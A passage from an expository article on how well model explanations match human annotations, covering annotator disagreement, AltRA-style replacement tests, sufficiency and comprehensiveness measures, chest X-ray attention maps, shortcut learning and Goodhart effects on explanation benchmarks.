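For labels, the match in step 1 is the share of other annotators who chose the same label. For free text, it can be any measure of similarity, and for marked words an evaluator could use IoU. A small panel can make a minority answer look as representative as the majority's. In the eight-word example, the model that marks words 7 and 8 ties with each of the three annotators. For instance, the model and annotator 1 both have a mean IoU of 0.50 with the other two annotators. If a fourth person had marked words 1 and 2, the model would score lower than each of the three people who chose those words.

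Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets of labels, ratings and short descriptions, with models from 2024 such as GPT-4o. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. They found that the test often needed only 50 to 100 items. Baghel and colleagues adapted the test to use Cohen's kappa and applied it to eight annotators' judgments of sentence plausibility. Two of the six models passed.

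The test assumes that the items are a random sample of those the model will face. It also assumes that the annotators are competent, since a model can pass by outperforming careless people. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues want every report to include the agreement between annotators. Finally, the test assumes that the group's collective answer is a fair substitute for the truth, so it cannot detect an error that the model shares with the annotators.

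Although the test compares the model with one person at a time, it still favours consensus. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model always gives the majority answer for labels and the mean for ratings. They acknowledge that in hate speech detection a single sensitive annotator, often from an underrepresented group, may be the one who notices the offence. For such tasks they suggest giving more weight to these annotators or to particular labels.

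Lopsided data can also make the results misleading. In one set of ratings, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, so a model that always gave the top score would pass regardless of the text. Counting word-by-word agreement on rationales would have the same flaw, but IoU avoids it.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor for datasets in which different people annotate different items, as is common in crowdsourcing. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human annotations for each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than 10% of the human disagreement, 1 − α, in at least 95% of the samples. For rationales with an alpha of 0.49, as in HateXplain, the mixed panel would need an alpha of at least about 0.44.

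With the most favourable prompting, models passed the test in 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations. One image dataset also had correct labels, so the test itself could be checked against them. Eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But in simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, because the annotators agreed too little for random answers to lower agreement much. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

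The test also has a stricter version for studies of disagreement, in which a model fails if it *raises* agreement too much. Another version repeats the test within each group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, although four models passed against the whole pool, only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. A failure in one group does not prove a poor fit, since a model can also fail because the data are too noisy.

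### When to keep disagreement and when to resolve it

The argument for keeping annotators' disagreements is strongest when they apply different standards to the same evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that some pairs of annotators in HateXplain highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. Each of the three models trained in the study matched the majority label on about 70% of the posts that divided annotators. An evaluation against majority labels would count these matches as successes and could not show whose judgments the models had missed.

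A good score against the majority label is also weak evidence that a model can predict where annotators disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These models were better at predicting the majority label than the proportion of annotators who disagreed with it.

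The argument for reviewing annotations is that a score that keeps all of them includes the annotators' mistakes. Under best match, a model gets full credit for repeating one annotator's mistake, and with three annotators, a soft annotation gives that mistake a weight of one third. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators withdrew explanations on review, which suggests that such mistakes can be common.

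Schouten and colleagues had annotators review their disagreements about toxic comments and sort them into four kinds: errors, cases where both answers were correct, disagreements that followed from an earlier one, and those that fitted none of these descriptions. The same sorting would help with rationales. If one annotator finds a post hateful and another does not, their different highlights follow from their labels and are not a separate disagreement about evidence.

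An evaluator can have annotators review their answers and still score the model against each annotator separately. In most cases, the review should come first. It is useful when a careful annotator would change an answer after a second look, for example after overlooking a tumour or misreading a sentence. Annotators should mark independently before the review, and the evaluator should keep those original marks, because people who see their colleagues' answers may defer to them.

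The right rule then depends on the disagreement that is left:

- If only slips and drawing habits divided the annotators, one corrected reference is enough.
- If an item has several sufficient reasons, best match is appropriate, provided that reviewers have removed reasons that do not support the label.
- If groups of annotators hold different standards, the evaluator can report a score for each group. An overall mean would depend on how many people from each group happened to take part.
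- If the question is how widely people share a view of each word, a soft annotation fits, but it needs many annotators. When half of all people would mark a word, the share among three annotators has a standard error of 0.29.

Scoring a model against each annotator separately does not determine whose annotations should count. *Beyond Consensus* notes that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between annotators without defining a fair result. An overseer who finds that a model agrees less with one group still has to decide whether that is a fault.

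### What a paper has to report

A reader can interpret a match score only if the paper gives the following information:

- Who the annotators were, what instructions they had, how many marked each item, and which items the researchers left out. If possible, the paper should also release each person's marks.
- How the researchers made the reference, including what they did with ties and empty annotations. The plan is not always enough. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), which scores one set of outputs against four labellings of the same items, a third annotation was supposed to follow whenever the first two differed. In practice it skipped some disagreements and covered some items on which the first two agreed.
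- The exact formula, the cut-off that turns a graded map into a set of words, and the treatment of partial overlaps. Both matching rules in *Same Output, Different Gold* require identical boundaries, so neither can separate a slightly shifted span from a missed one.
- The annotators' scores against one another under the same rule, with the same number of comparisons, along with the score of a random map or a position control and, where the data allow, an estimate of the ceiling.
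- The model's score against each annotator or group, and its rank under at least two of the four rules.
- The variation across training runs and across samples of items, and how the researchers chose the layer, attention weights or loss function. If they picked the version that matched people best, they should report its score on items that played no part in the choice.

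## What a match with human marks says about a model's reasons

Disagreement between annotators makes a match score noisy and lowers the highest score a model can reach. More annotators, clearer instructions and review can reduce that problem. But even if every annotator marked the same words and the model's attention map highlighted exactly those words, the match would not show that the model relied on them to make its prediction.

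In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) imagine replacing a system with one that decides differently but keeping the old explanation. The explanation would no longer describe how the system works, but its match score would stay the same.

A perfect score is therefore informative only if the map shows what the model used and if a closer match means better reasons. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly by changing the input and recording how the output changes.

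### Whether people's evidence is enough for the model

Carton and colleagues ran such tests on human rationales from six collections of texts in 2020. They used two measures:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p_full − p_marked)

comprehensiveness = max(0, p_full − p_rest)

Here p_full is the probability the model gives its chosen label when it reads the whole text, p_marked is the probability it gives that label when it reads only the marked words, and p_rest is the probability when it reads only the unmarked words. If a classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 0.90 for a whole post, 0.70 for the marked words and 0.20 for the rest, sufficiency is 0.80 and comprehensiveness is 0.70. Words that fully account for a decision score high on both.

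Human rationales often scored poorly on tests of whether a model relies on the marked words. For RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT and the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested, their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5, so the model often kept much of its confidence when those words were removed. On five of the six collections, the marked words were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

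A low value can come from a problem with the annotation, the model or the measure. In one text about an album, annotators marked the release date but not the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another text, they marked one personal attack and missed a second, so removing the marked words changed almost nothing. In a third, they marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences. Those words were enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model had not learned the contrast. The measure failed on a harmless comment with no marked words, where sufficiency was 0.971 because the model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text.

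Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the marked words alone. On three of the six collections, this model was more accurate than one trained and tested on whole texts. People's marks can therefore contain enough evidence for a good decision even when a particular model uses different evidence. If a model also relies on unmarked words, a faithful map has to highlight those words, which lowers the map's match score.

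These tests also have weaknesses. A text with words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* to raise both scores greatly without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts.

### Whether maps find evidence that is known to matter

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested attention maps on cases in which the region marked by experts demonstrably mattered to the model. They asked six vision-language models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and kept a case only if it passed three tests:

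1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image-editing program removed the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stayed the same when the program altered the rest of the image instead.

This left 3,940 cases. The team compared the marked regions with maps from 11 existing methods and from its own method, MedFocus. The table gives the mean IoU for some of these methods on three collections of X-rays, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

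| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image in turn) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| MedFocus | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Gradient-weighted attention had the highest IoU of the existing methods on two of the three collections. But its boxes almost always contained the entire marked region, and most of the boxes' area lay outside that region. The method seems to have highlighted nearly everything, so even an IoU of 0.39 can come from a map that hardly distinguishes one part of an image from another.

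Overlap may be too strict a test, because a model can depend on the marked region while using only part of it. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion highlighted lay inside the marked region but covered only 37% of it. Such a map could be faithful despite its IoU of 0.22. On VinDr-CXR, however, 78% of the area that occlusion highlighted lay outside the marked region.

MedFocus blacks out a box around one anatomical structure at a time, such as the heart or a lung, and selects the structure whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. Its list of structures comes from ImaGenome, which may partly explain why it does best on ImaGenome. Its results also give some support to match scores, because the overlap between MedFocus boxes and expert boxes was generally lowest when the model answered wrongly, higher for correct answers that failed the editing tests, and highest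 for those that passed. A match score may therefore be more informative about a model's reasons when the map comes from an experiment on the model.

Few cases passed the editing tests. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered correctly and passed the tests on only 2.3% of questions. The other correct answers may still have rested on good evidence, since the editing program may have left traces of a finding or the X-ray may have shown it in more than one place.

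### Similar predictions, different maps

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* tested whether models that predict human judgments about equally well also highlight the same evidence. The April 2026 study used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. It trained ten versions of each of six image networks to predict the average ratings.

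| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Same, after removing image quality | Agreement between Grad-CAM maps of the ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The best networks reached about 80% of the ceiling. Different versions of the same network produced similar maps, partly because the study retrained only the last layers of each network. Agreement between different networks was much weaker. For maps made by blacking out small patches, it was close to zero on average, and only the two VGG networks agreed moderately, at 0.35.

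Even if annotators had all marked the same region in these pictures, networks that predict equally well could have received very different match scores. The study had no human marks, so it cannot show which network would have scored best. It also cannot show whether the networks used different evidence or the maps misrepresented the evidence they used.

VGG19 predicted people's authenticity ratings better than EfficientNetB3 did, but apparently by tracking image quality, which the ratings closely followed. Once the study removed the effect of quality, VGG19 had almost no predictive ability left. A stable map cannot reveal this reliance on quality, because it shows where the evidence lies but not which property of it the network used. One network might use a face because it is blurred and another because its expression looks unreal, but both maps would highlight the face and match an annotator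 who had marked it.

### Whether maps reveal wrong answers

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether attention maps help detect a classifier's errors at a new hospital. In November 2026 they reported results for two classifiers, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested each on 303,768 decisions about X-rays from the NIH, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the model and the site, 47% to 66% of the findings the classifiers reported were wrong.

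The hit rates mentioned earlier, 57.5% for a classifier and 88.8% for radiologists, come from DenseNet-121 and the Stanford X-rays. The transformer's hit rate was only 38.1%. But hit rates cannot expose a false report, because no radiologist outlines a finding that isn't there. Chapagai and colleagues therefore measured how far each map concentrated on the chest as a whole:

concentration = share of the map inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

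A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. The team then used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well this score separated correct reports from false ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct report scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121.

| X-rays | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of the map's concentration | Change from adding concentration to a confidence-based detector |
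|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For both classifiers at all three sites, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding the map to a detector calibrated on NIH data. Among NIH reports made with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often false. In Hanoi the reverse was true, so adding the map made the DenseNet-121 detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of findings at each hospital explains much of the change.

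DenseNet-121's maps concentrated on the chest, a coarse standard, whether the model's reports were right or wrong. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, give reason to doubt that outlines of specific findings would work better. They compared maps from three classifiers with boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. When a classifier reported the wrong finding, its map still tended to highlight a real abnormality. In just over half of one classifier's misses, the map highlighted the finding it had failed to report. Pathologists make similar errors when they look at the right tissue and misread it.

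Match scores are also impractical as warnings during everyday use, because anyone who has a radiologist's marks for a new X-ray usually has the radiologist's diagnosis too and can compare it with the model's. The scores are more useful for testing a model in advance, when an evaluator wants to know whether its correct answers rest on the right evidence.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose an evaluator tests 10,000 decisions, of which 5% rest on the wrong evidence, and flags those with a low match score. This flags 80% of the 500 bad decisions but also 30% of the 9,500 sound ones.

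| Share of sound decisions that set off the alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 400 | 2,850 | 12% |
| 10% | 400 | 950 | 30% |

Both rates are realistic for an alarm that goes off when the peak of the map falls outside the reference outline. On the Stanford X-rays, this happened for 31% of the findings that DenseNet-121 correctly reported, while 11% of the points that radiologists marked fell outside the outline. A model that located findings as well as those radiologists would therefore set off the alarm in about one decision in nine.

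Annotator disagreement raises the false alarm rate most on disputed items. Suppose 500 of 10,000 decisions are bad, and both good and bad decisions are split evenly between clear and disputed items. If the false alarm rate is 10% on clear items and 50% on disputed ones, the overall rate is 30%. If the alarm catches 80% of bad decisions in both groups, about 30% of alarms on clear items are correct, compared with 8% on disputed ones. An evaluator who checks only the clear items has 675 alarms to investigate instead of 3,250, but finds only 200 of the 500 bad decisions.

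The alarm is more useful when the failure is widespread. If half of a model's decisions rest on the wrong evidence, the original alarm, with its 30% false alarm rate, is correct 73% of the times it goes off. The share of decisions that set it off also rises from 32.5% to 55%, a difference large enough to detect with a few hundred items.

### Gross failures

The case for match scores is strongest when a model relies on something clearly irrelevant. Annotators don't need to agree on how far an outline should extend into hazy lung tissue to see that a model should not diagnose heart disease from a patient's shoulder. Some shortcuts are equally easy to recognise, such as hospital tokens on X-rays, which *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) describes as typical examples.

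Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) deliberately produced such a failure in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts on X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In the training data, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest, so the classifier could do well by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. The test data reversed this pattern.

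The biased classifier had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for an unbiased one trained and tested on data in which the source gave no clue. The biased classifier's average attention map showed more reliance on the shoulder. The reference was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, so annotators had nothing to disagree about. Mean IoU with that circle was 0.33 for the biased classifier and 0.42 for the unbiased one.

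The match score therefore changed as it should, but an evaluator who saw only the 0.33 would not have known it was low. The average map was more informative because it showed where the unexpected evidence was.

Some serious failures barely lower a match score. For example, Wienholt and colleagues found a shortcut in which a classifier detects a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. A drain often lies in or near the area a radiologist would outline, so a map that highlights the drain may overlap with the outline. Comparing the classifier's performance with and without drains reveals the problem without any map. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

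### Training a model to match the marks

Developers can raise a match score by training the model on human marks. Viviano and colleagues tried this to correct the biased heart classifier. One method, GradMask, penalises the classifier when its gradients give importance to pixels outside the marked region. Another, ActDiff, trains it to form similar internal representations of an X-ray and of a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled. A third method trains the classifier on the shuffled copies.

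| Training | AUC | Mean IoU with the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, biased data | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| ActDiff, biased data | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| GradMask, biased data | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled copies, biased data | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary, unbiased data | 0.93 | 0.42 |

With either ActDiff or GradMask, the biased classifier had a higher match score than the unbiased one, but its AUC hardly improved. An evaluator who relied on the match score would have preferred either version to the unbiased classifier, which worked. Viviano and colleagues point out that the methods cannot remove misleading features inside the marked region. If the two collections also differed in contrast, for instance, the classifier could still have recognised an image's source from the heart and lungs.

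Making the maps by another method would not have exposed the problem. The table uses integrated gradients, but ActDiff also raised the IoU of occlusion maps from 0.41 to 0.62.

The opposite happened in a second experiment, on pneumonia, where the direction of the X-ray beam predicted the diagnosis in the training data. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while overlap with the radiologists' boxes (IoU) fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Viviano and colleagues used small datasets with extreme biases, so they do not claim that overlap and accuracy are never related. In a simpler test with artificial images, the two rose together.

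Training on human marks can still be worthwhile if it improves the model. But the match score then measures how well the training worked and is no longer an independent check on the model's reasons. For that, an evaluator needs a test that was not used in training, such as data in which a suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

Developers can weaken the check without training on the marks, by repeatedly choosing whichever system scores best. Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, where systems answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by a score that combines answer accuracy with how closely the selected sentences match those people chose.

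Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowd workers rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the workers' ratings were below 0.5. Across successive 12-month windows of submissions, the correlation between the ranking score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. This fits Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But ten systems are too few to establish a trend, and the workers rated how useful and understandable the explanations seemed, not whether they were faithful.

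### Why annotators should mark first

A match score can also rise because people's judgments change. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments written by a language model alter people's judgments about everyday situations. They had GPT-4o argue for and against the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions. They then collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average change from ratings that other people had given without seeing an argument. Each cell gives the figure for questions about social situations first, then the figure for questions about general knowledge.

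| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |

Arguments against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a point, although the questions required only common sense. For example, GPT-4o generated the argument that a bedroom was an implausible place to listen to the radio in private because many households share bedrooms. Even arguments for a correct answer lowered its rating, perhaps because defending something obvious made people doubt it.

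The baseline ratings came from an earlier study, so differences between the two rounds may explain some of the changes. Those differences cannot explain the gap between the groups that read opposing arguments about the same answers. On questions about social situations, people who read an argument for the correct answer rated it 3.84 on average, while those who read an argument against it rated it 2.72.

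Palta and colleagues studied ratings of answers, but marks of evidence could shift in the same way. Suppose a model highlights six words, and an annotator working alone would also mark six, three of which match the model's. The IoU is 0.33. If the annotator sees the model's explanation first and replaces two of the non-matching words with words the model highlighted, the IoU rises to 0.71, although the model has not changed. Annotators therefore need to finish marking before they see the model's answer or explanation.
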